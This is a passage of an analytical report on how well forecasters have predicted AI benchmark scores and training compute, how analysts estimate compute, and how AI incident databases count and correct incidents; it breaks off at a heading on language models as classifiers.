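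Forecasters also had to choose which trend to extend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. Todd often hedged by assuming a pace between the old one and the new one, which was reasonable but produced forecasts that were too low.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI capabilities earned them largely by trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo expects this method to help less in future, because politics and economics will increasingly determine how AI develops, and the same forecasters have forecast those less well. This matters less to an official who only needs a forecast of next year's benchmark scores.

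### Outdated baselines

A forecaster can predict growth correctly and still be wrong because the starting figure is out of date. The AI Digest survey gave respondents a combined revenue of $4.7 billion for the three companies, but that total relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of 2024, the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

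The outdated baseline mattered more in the panel's forecast of METR's time horizon. Panelists saw a baseline of 1.5 hours, and the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours implied a doubling about every seven months. Starting from Mythos's 3.1 hours, the same growth would have led to about seven hours by the end of the year. Todd dates the three-hour result to April, so the baseline was probably out of date within days of the survey opening, if not before.

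This is the easiest of the errors to fix. An organiser can check the baseline on the day the questions open and again before they close, and tell everyone if it has changed. Fixing it is harder when companies have stronger models they haven't released, because a public score then reflects what AI could do some months ago.

### Results that depend on what companies report

Forecasting questions about the best score on a benchmark cover only published scores. The Cybench respondents who expected companies to hide strong results were wrong in 2025, but their concern was reasonable. If they had been right, the forecast would have looked accurate but given officials too little information about the danger.

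Even the near-perfect accuracy of the RE-Bench forecast depends on who ran the test. The result of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Nobody had evaluated two other strong models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the forecast might have been too low. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first reported a result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

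When a forecasting question depends on a company's own risk rating, the company can make it unanswerable by no longer issuing that rating. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, the risk that models could manipulate people. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and the question was never resolved.

The wording of a question can have the same effect. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that on 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, though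 most officials who asked the question would probably have wanted to know about it.

Readers can also misunderstand what a forecast measures. LEAP asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and corrected it after readers objected. A panelist could be almost certain that progress would be slow and still expect 23% of the panel to disagree.

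### Paid tournaments, free surveys and trend lines

There is little sign that the paid tournaments did better than surveys, which we would expect if payment made people research more carefully. The Metaculus tournament had prizes, but its forecasters underestimated benchmark progress. The 2022 tournament rewarded accuracy, but both of its groups also underestimated benchmark progress. The AI Digest survey ranked its respondents but seems to have offered them no money, and it has the best record on benchmarks of the three.

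An older survey, from 2016, also did well without tying pay to accuracy. It asked 352 AI scientists to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written after the launch of ChatGPT, judged their forecasts about right overall, but the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Forecasts can be about right across a long list of milestones and still be badly wrong about the technology that turns out to matter most.

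These results don't show that prizes are useless, because the groups answered different questions in different years, and the AI Digest respondents already expected fast progress in what turned out to be a year of fast progress. A fair test would randomly assign people to paid and unpaid groups and ask both the same questions about AI.

The closest thing to a shared question is the best FrontierMath performance at the end of 2025. Early that year, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, from 15 people. The AI Digest median was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. With so few forecasters, this is weak evidence about Metaculus in general, but it shows that people who follow AI closely can overestimate its progress.

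The choice of forecasters may matter more than the prize. Prieto describes an earlier series of AI questions that Metaculus put to a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. They averaged 1.77 on numerical questions, compared with 0.70 in the prize tournament, and showed no bias. But only 11 of those questions had resolved, so this is weak evidence at best.

The only formal comparison of forecasts with a simple trend line comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute applied two mechanical rules to the 38 resolved questions, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend line.

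The comparison covers all 38 questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Mechanical rules do well on such questions, so the result doesn't show how they would have done on AI alone. Extrapolating a trend in AI also requires judgement about the doubling time. From METR's baseline of 1.5 hours in April 2026, a doubling every seven months leads to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while a doubling every four months leads to 6.4. An analyst could easily calculate both numbers, so a tournament is worth paying for only if it's better at choosing between them, which hasn't been shown so far.

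### Averaging forecasts that share an error

Averaging forecasts works well when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel. If each forecaster is typically off by 20 percentage points on a benchmark score, and their errors are independent, an average of ten forecasts is typically off by about 6 points and an average of 100 by 2.

If the errors are correlated, much of the benefit disappears. For n forecasters whose errors have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the average has a standard deviation of

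σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of 0.5, an average of ten forecasts is off by about 15 points and an average of 100 by about 14, so paying for 90 more forecasters would improve accuracy very little.

Nobody has published this correlation for human forecasts of AI, but the record suggests that it is high. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament all occurred, but superforecasters gave them an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%. Weighting the two groups equally would have produced about 17%.

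Adding people from other professions may not help much. In LEAP's first three surveys, the institute made 408 pairwise comparisons between the forecasts of economists, computer scientists, industry employees and policy experts. It found statistically significant differences in 32, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Forecasting bots also tend to share their large errors.

Forecast errors are also correlated across questions. If the four AI results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and the experts' about one in 500. But a single mistake about how fast language models were improving could have spoiled all four forecasts. An overseer who sees ten benchmark forecasts of slow progress therefore has less evidence than ten independent forecasts would provide.

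A good general record is only limited evidence that forecasts in a particular area are reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

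The median also doesn't show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each expert is. Murphy and colleagues found that these two sources each accounted for about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts, so an official who consults only one expert misses about half of it.

Even the full spread of forecasts can be too narrow. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers to answer questions about AI with ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. When the question was how the best system would rank in a programming contest, Carlini points out in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could be right, whatever the result. In LEAP's LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. According to Todd's figures, models had reached 53% by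 the end of 2025.

An overseer could correct for the bias by raising every forecast, but this would have made the SWE-Bench Verified and Metaculus FrontierMath forecasts less accurate. It is probably safer to leave the median unadjusted and treat its date as unreliable. Before officials adopt a rule that depends on a capability the experts expect in 2030, they should check whether the rule would still work if the capability arrived next year.

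## The record of crowd estimates of training compute

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their leading models, so people who forecast it often never learn how accurate they were. Crowds on Metaculus and on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, have still made forecasts. Several of their questions closed without an answer, and others take their answer from an outside estimate, usually Epoch AI's. Judging these crowds therefore requires knowing how Epoch AI makes its estimates.

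### How analysts make the estimate

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. One counts the arithmetic. Each parameter, an adjustable number inside the model, takes part in about two operations for every token (a word or piece of a word) that passes forward through the model. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in total. If the model reads its training data once,

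compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The February 2023 blog post *GPT-4 Predictions* lists 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The formula multiplies these two numbers together and then by six, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's database lists 3.14 × 10^23. For newer models that use only some of their parameters on each token, analysts count only the active ones.

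The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run achieves, typically 30–50% for a large run. OpenAI reported that one version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation and a number format in which that chip can do 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds a day, then by the speed and by 0.3, gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilisation the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22. Because the estimate depends on the assumed utilisation, Epoch AI prefers to count the arithmetic operations directly when it can.

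Developers often reveal too little for either method. The analysts then look for a training cost that they can divide by the rental price of chips, or they work backwards from benchmark scores. The benchmark method's average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Its estimate for DeepSeek-V2, whose training compute is known, was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while they answer and so score better than their training compute would suggest. In its mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, only one figure, for Inflection-2, came directly from the developer, and eight models had no figure.

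### What the confidence grades mean

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database a grade, which stands for a 90% range around the estimate. The last column shows each grade's range for a model estimated at exactly 10^26 FLOP.

| Grade | Typical evidence | Range | For an estimate of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | The developer reports the figure, or everything except utilisation | Within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
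| Likely | An important detail is missing, such as the number format | Within a factor of 10 | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | Analysts have to guess the hardware and training time within credible limits | Within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

The top of the range for the "speculative" grade is almost 1,000 times the bottom. But the grade reflects the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, so the analysts may know the compute better than the grade implies. For example, they graded Claude Opus 4 "speculative" but gave it a range whose top is only four times the bottom.

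Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a more typical case. Anthropic's comments suggested that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated that training used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. The whole range is above the EU's threshold, and only the top of it reaches California's. Even a ninefold range can be precise enough for an official if the legal threshold falls outside it.

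### Two crowds on GPT-4

The best-looking crowd result comes from Metaculus' *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (2022), a question that the user Tamay wrote in January. The 43 forecasters' final median was 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Metaculus resolved the question at 2.1 × 10^25. The crowd was off by a factor of 1.6, less than the average error of Epoch AI's benchmark method.

But the forecasters could keep updating until the question resolved in October 2023. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so the final median came seven months after the release. The resolving figure is the same as Epoch AI's estimate, which is based on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure, and Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate in the guide to its methods. The crowd's median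 may have been close to the analysts' estimate because both groups had read the same reports.

*GPT-4 Predictions* is a better guide to what an outsider could work out beforehand, because it appeared a month before the release. It assumed that training used 2,000 to 15,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each doing 160 trillion useful operations a second, for one to six months. The median estimate was 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the figure that Metaculus later used, and the middle half of the range ran from 3.2 × 10^24 to 9.7 × 10^24. The method was sound, but the inputs were probably too low. Commenters pointed out that Microsoft had built OpenAI a machine with 10,000 GPUs in 2020 and had since expanded it, so more than 15,000 was plausible.

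Metaculus had a second question on the same quantity, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used* (Barnett, 2022), which opened in November 2022. Its 24 forecasters ended with a median of 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the first crowd's. When 21 of them had answered, Metaculus showed an interquartile range of 2.0 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24. That implies at least a 75% chance that GPT-4 was below the EU's threshold of 10^25, while the first crowd's median was above it, so an official who consulted both would have got opposite answers about whether GPT-4 crossed the threshold. The most likely explanation is that few people returned to the second question after more information came out.

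Metaculus closed the second question in January 2025 as "ambiguous", so nobody got a score. It had settled the first 15 months earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI had learned the true number in either case, so whether a question about a secret gets an answer seems to depend on its wording and on who resolves it.

### Questions that closed without an answer

Forecasts of parameter counts have followed the same pattern. *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* (Beck, 2022) drew 70 forecasters, whose median estimate was 1.8 trillion. An earlier Metaculus question, *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)* (2020), drew 110 forecasters, whose median was 3.6 trillion. Both questions resolved as ambiguous. An analyst who put these medians into the six-times formula would get compute figures that differed by a factor of two.

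With Barnett's question, that makes about 200 forecasters, counting repeats, who never learned how accurate they were. On Manifold, a trader who had just bet on GPT-5's parameter count asked whether the market would ever resolve, and another replied that it might if details leaked. Few people will spend a week researching a question that may never resolve.

Crowds did better when developers were more open. On the Metaculus question *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, the median forecast for one date was equivalent to 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the result was 1.2 × 10^24. A record that low must date from before GPT-4, when Microsoft and DeepMind were publishing parameter and token counts for their largest language models, so anyone could calculate the training compute.

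### GPT-5 and the trend line

Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* had 17 traders. A few months before the model came out in August 2025, their odds were:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 5 × 10^25 | 1% |
| 5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 | 10% |
| 1.5 × 10^26 to 4.5 × 10^26 | 28% |
| 4.5 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 | 31% |
| 1.4 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 | 22% |
| Above 4 × 10^27 | 7% |

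One commenter based a high estimate for GPT-5 on xAI's Grok 3, released that February, which Epoch AI put at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The commenter reasoned that compute for frontier models was doubling about every five months and that GPT-5 would probably follow Grok 3 by four to seven months. That gives 8 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, or roughly 10^27.

In September, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 had very likely used less than OpenAI's previous large model. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both are right, the trend line was at least 15 times too high, and traders had given only 11% probability to the ranges where the true figure lay. But the GPT-4.5 figure may be low. The September article uses rough costs of $200 million for GPT-4.5's main training phase and $500 million for Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at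 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same price per operation, GPT-4.5 would have used about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Even then, traders seem to have been wrong to put a 60% probability on values above 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The trend broke because OpenAI changed its method. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the later phases that refine it. From late 2024, new techniques in the later phases let them cut first-phase compute by roughly a factor of ten for the same performance. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and didn't have time to apply these techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one.

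The commenter had also extended a trend in the largest training runs, which don't necessarily produce the best models. Epoch AI notes that the largest runs were growing fivefold a year, while most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. The commenter would have needed to know OpenAI's plans to choose the right trend for GPT-5.

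### Waiting for Epoch AI

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will use at least 10^27 FLOP to train one model before June 2027. The developer's statement takes precedence. If there is none, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate and ignore its confidence grade. A "speculative" estimate of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP would therefore resolve the question as yes, although that grade allows for a true figure anywhere from 3.5 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^28.

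Other questions have similar rules. The Manifold market on GPT-5 resolves to the first credible estimate in a named database if OpenAI reports nothing. Another Manifold market, on whether any training run will cost over $1 billion by the end of 2026, resolves according to Epoch AI's data.

These rules at least produce an answer, but they change what forecasters have to predict. Suppose a forecaster has good evidence that a new model used 6 × 10^26 FLOP but expects Epoch AI to put it at 1.2 × 10^27. On the RAND question, the forecast likely to score best is close to 100%, unless the developer seems likely to publish the true number. The forecaster also has to guess whether Epoch AI will publish any estimate for the model. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, just as it had ten months earlier, when the question opened. At fivefold growth a year, the record would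 have reached almost 2 × 10^27 by then. Growth may have slowed, or a developer may have passed 10^27 without outsiders being able to tell.

Agreement between a crowd and Epoch AI is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The crowd may have copied Epoch AI's method, relied on the same leak, or predicted its analysts' habits. Reciprocal scoring and other schemes that pay people without a true answer to score them against have the same weakness, but here many forecasters may not realise they are in such a scheme.

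Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020) asked 23 forecasters to predict what someone named Buck would forecast, after looking into the matter, for the largest training run before 2030. Resolving the question required only Buck's opinion, which was due within a month, but it still resolved as ambiguous.

### What a crowd could add

Crowds can estimate a model's training compute before analysts do. The data researcher Hannah Ritchie reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) that half the models on a widely used chart of Epoch AI's data have no compute estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. The GPT-5 market was open more than a year before the model's release. Its odds covered a nearly hundredfold range, which was too wide to be much help in judging whether the model would cross a legal threshold, but would at least have shown an official with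 no other figure how uncertain outsiders were.

New evidence would be more valuable than another median. The unpaid readers who corrected the chip count in *GPT-4 Predictions* gave its author a specific fact to check. For the 10^27 question, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) provides similar evidence, reporting that one site could do that many runs each month by December 2025. Twenty times 2.1 × 10^25 is 4.2 × 10^26, so the site could have reached 10^27 in about ten weeks if its owner had used all of it for one model. Lee expected the largest site to have more than doubled that capacity by the end of 2026. This doesn't show that anyone did such a run, but it rules out a shortage of chips as a reason to answer no.

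To get evidence, an organiser could ask forecasters separately for the number of chips, the length of the run and the number of tokens, and require a source for each. Officials could then see whether two similar estimates came from different facts or from the same rumour. The organiser should also collect the forecasts before Epoch AI publishes its estimate, since later forecasts may only copy it. A reward for documents about chips might produce more evidence than either step, if people who have such documents are willing to come forward.

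### The 2022 forecasts of spending

Forecasters have also tried to predict compute through its cost. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, they estimated how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later compared these estimates with Epoch AI's figures.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
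|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth afterwards | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |

The growth ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the forecasters' are 90% ranges for the average up to 2050 and Epoch AI's is an 80% range based on past trends. Still, the forecasts look far too low. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, a 2025 model, cost around $500 million to train. If the experts' median grew for a year at the fastest rate in their range, it would reach $72 million, and the superforecasters' would reach $39 million. Even at Epoch AI's fastest rate, the cost would have reached only $220 million by 2025. The $500 million is itself an outsider's estimate, but it would have to be seven times too high for the experts' $72 million to be right.

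The forecasters gave reasons that must have seemed sensible in 2022. Some noted that the cost of the largest runs had stayed around $10 million for several years, and others that Meta and Google were cutting budgets. One team thought that a shortage of text would limit models and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 36 times as much compute as Chinchilla. OpenAI secretly finished training it while the tournament was still going on, so the forecasters were partly predicting something that had already happened.

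Mistakes like these can spread into other estimates. Epoch AI had built a model of when AI might raise world economic growth above 15% a year. The median date was 2036 with the model's default inputs, 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and 2052 with the experts'. Growth in spending accounted for more of the difference than any other input.

### What disclosure and inspection would add

A developer can settle a lot about training compute in one sentence, as a recent partial disclosure by Anthropic showed. On 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published data on how well Anthropic's models predict text. The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) highlighted its statement that Anthropic's frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them considerably less. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic added on X that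 this included the later phases of training.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates compute as an outsider, replied that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series. He now thinks some of those models were below 10^26, and he has cut his estimate of the hardware behind them from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. The statement also makes Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 look a little high, though the statement covers only models released in 2026 and Opus 4 came out in 2025.

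The threshold that matters in California is 10^26. But Anthropic made its claim only about "most" of its models and didn't name the exceptions, which are the ones an official would want to know about. Nesov suspects the exceptions include Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. Nobody outside the company has checked the claim.

Ritchie argues that companies could publish a figure for every model the same day, because they already have to track compute for regulators. A reader objected that companies count operations differently, and that an operation on an old chip isn't worth the same as one on a new chip. The objection is fair, because Nesov's original guess counted operations in a less precise number format than the one he now thinks Anthropic used. Epoch AI makes no adjustment for formats. It also asks whether a small model's total should include the compute of a larger model that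 wrote its training data. A disclosure rule would have to settle such details, and anyone who writes a forecasting question should too.

Inspectors could check the published figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job with its chip type, its chip-hours and the model it served. They argue that strong auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. They want to measure how companies divide compute between research and other uses, but an inspector could add up the same logs for a single model instead of guessing the number of chips or the length of the run. An estimate accurate to within 6% would show whether almost any model had crossed a compute threshold, whereas Epoch AI's best grade allows an error of a factor of three. The proposal is untested, though Anthropic has gone some way towards it.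 Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access to its internal data.

Verified figures would also make crowds more useful, because organisers could learn which forecasters to trust. OpenAI could start by publishing the training compute of GPT-4, which is now too old for the number to be much of a trade secret. That would show which of the two Metaculus crowds was closer, and whether the figure used to resolve the first question was right.

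## The record of attempts to count AI incidents

Nobody knows how many AI incidents happened last year. Most public totals come from databases of news reports, and the two best known give very different totals. The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held about 17,600 incidents and hazards from all years by September 2026.

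### How a news story becomes an incident

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database through a form on its website. Most people send news articles, and a few send academic papers, legal filings or social media posts. Editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event into one incident. They define an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors record public allegations without ruling on whether every claim is true, according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026).

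Richards, Benn and Zilka found in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that the database had 962 incidents, based on 4,743 reports, by March 2025. Most submitters had sent a single report, but a handful had sent hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 1,460 incidents about a year later. Most contributors submit incidents they read about in articles rather than searching systematically, so the total depends a lot on what a small number of people happen to read.

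The OECD's monitor finds incidents in news articles rather than relying on people to submit them. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards and everything else. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident but hasn't yet.

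### Why the totals can't be compared

The AI Incident Database's total of 362 for 2025 comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which gives 233 for 2024. The total covers one year and excludes hazards, while the OECD's 17,600 covers every year and includes them. A fairer comparison uses only the OECD's incidents, which averaged 326 a month over the six months to January 2026. That is about 3,900 a year, or about 11 times the AI Incident Database's 2025 total.

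Some of the remaining gap exists because the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* searches in more languages, but the monitor also counts some events more than once. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story a week later can become a second incident. In mid-September 2026, its 17 latest entries included eight hazards, most of them warnings or calls for regulation. Two of the eight described the same call by AI company leaders to slow development. The other nine were incidents. One of them was Iowa's plan for spending a legal settlement with Meta, so it was dated by the news rather than the harm.

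Mengesha and colleagues show how much a count depends on its definition. They asked how often chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations where American users wanted help.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |
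| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Six of the 12 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025 were individual cases. Three were safety tests, and three were general stories, such as one about how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The estimate in the last row relies on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT and assumes other chatbots behave the same way, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. Even so, an official who asked for "the number of incidents" in 2025 could reasonably get 3 or 4 million as the answer.

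### The stages before an incident is counted

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass to appear in a database. The table's last column gives examples of what each stage tends to filter out.

| Stage | What has to happen | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Harm occurs and somebody could notice it | Slow harm spread thinly over many people |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises that AI was involved | Harm that looks like human error |
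| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | Harm in sectors with no regulator |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Harm that a company prefers to keep quiet |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Stories in local or non-English media |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Harm with no single identifiable event |

The losses compound across the six stages. If 80% of incidents passed each stage, the database would contain 26% of them, and if 60% did, it would contain 5%. These pass rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

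They also differ greatly between kinds of incident. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car will probably pass every stage, because a regulator investigates it and newspapers cover it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

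An undercount would matter less if it were stable, because officials could still see whether incidents were becoming more common. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and penalises those that don't. From January 2019 to February 2025, the companies reported up to 22 collisions a month, while the AI Incident Database recorded at most four self-driving incidents in any month. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and allowing for late news reports did not make it statistically significant.

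In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell almost to zero, but the AI Incident Database showed an increase in self-driving incidents because of the press coverage. The database and the collision counts don't cover quite the same events, since the database includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas with a human driver. Even so, the two correlate so weakly that an official couldn't have used the database to tell whether collisions were rising or falling.

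Few other kinds of AI incident have mandatory reports to compare with. The EU's new reports of serious incidents won't help outsiders much, because they go to several authorities, none of which is required to combine or publish them.

### Correcting for late reports

Recent months tend to look too quiet because some of their incidents haven't reached the news yet. Public health agencies have the same problem with reports of disease, and Abraham and colleagues borrow their solution. They measure the delays between past incidents and the news reports about them, fit a curve to those delays, and use it to estimate how many recent incidents are still missing:

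corrected count = recorded count / share of reports expected by now

For self-driving cars, their curve implies that about 59% of reports appear within 30 days and 82% within 180 days. If the database held ten incidents that were 30 days old, the corrected count would be 10 / 0.59, or about 17.

Each kind of incident needs its own curve. The average delay for self-driving car incidents was 170 days, whereas half of the deepfake reports since 2021 appeared within a day. The method assumes future delays will resemble past ones, which may not hold if a new law speeds up disclosure or editors fall behind. It also leaves out incidents that nobody ever reports.

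### Correcting for growth in use

More incidents may mean that AI has become more dangerous, or only that more people are using it. To separate the two, Abraham and colleagues divide the number of incidents by a measure of use. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AI Incident Database recorded 39 self-driving incidents, and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives a rate of 1.7 incidents per million miles. The rate appeared to fall over the period while the raw count stayed flat, but the fall could easily have been due to chance. The rate is slightly too high because some of the incidents happened outside California.

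Most AI systems have no measure of use equivalent to miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of people who had starred, or bookmarked, eight open-source tools on GitHub, giving less weight to older stars. They also adjusted for how often people searched for "deepfake" on Google. After these corrections, incidents appeared to jump in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. But people can star a tool without using it, and the eight tools don't include commercial products, so the corrected figures are weak evidence about the risk from each use.

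*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attempted the same correction for generative AI and the most advanced models as a whole. It combined the AI Incident Database's figures with lawsuits, banned accounts and other company disclosures into an index of incidents, which roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Its index of use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years.

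Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the paper openly acknowledges the result's weaknesses. The result rests on three years of data, and the index mixes harm that happened with harm that companies prevented. Newspapers may also report fewer AI failures as such failures become routine, which would make AI appear to be getting safer even if only the coverage had changed.

An overseer needs both the rate and the total. In the self-harm example, conversations in which users wanted help rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while the share with a harmful response fell from 60% to 33%. The lower share suggests safeguards improved. But the number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds, and an agency deciding how many investigators to hire should plan for the larger total.

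### Estimating what both lists missed

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the size of a population from two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease their records miss. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

Suppose one list has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 120 appear on both. The first list contains 120 of the second list's 300 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total must be 400 / 0.4 = 1,000. In general,

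total = (size of list A × size of list B) / number on both lists

The two lists contain 580 different incidents between them, so the method implies that both missed another 420.

This works only if being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, but newspapers covered only 500, and both lists draw on the same newspapers. If the first list includes 400 of the covered incidents (80%) and the second includes 300 (60%), they would share about 240, and the formula would give 400 × 300 / 240 = 500. The estimate would leave out the 500 incidents that newspapers didn't cover.

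Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on many of the same sources, so the method would probably give too low a total for them. Other errors would make the total too high. If an analyst failed to match 30 of the 120 shared incidents because the two lists described them differently, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,333. Duplicates in the OECD monitor would also raise it.

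A regulator could get a better second list by inspecting the logs of randomly chosen companies. If inspectors found 50 incidents and the AI Incident Database contained five of them, the regulator could estimate that the database includes about 10% of the incidents that companies log. The estimate would still leave out incidents the companies hadn't noticed.

### Language models as classifiers

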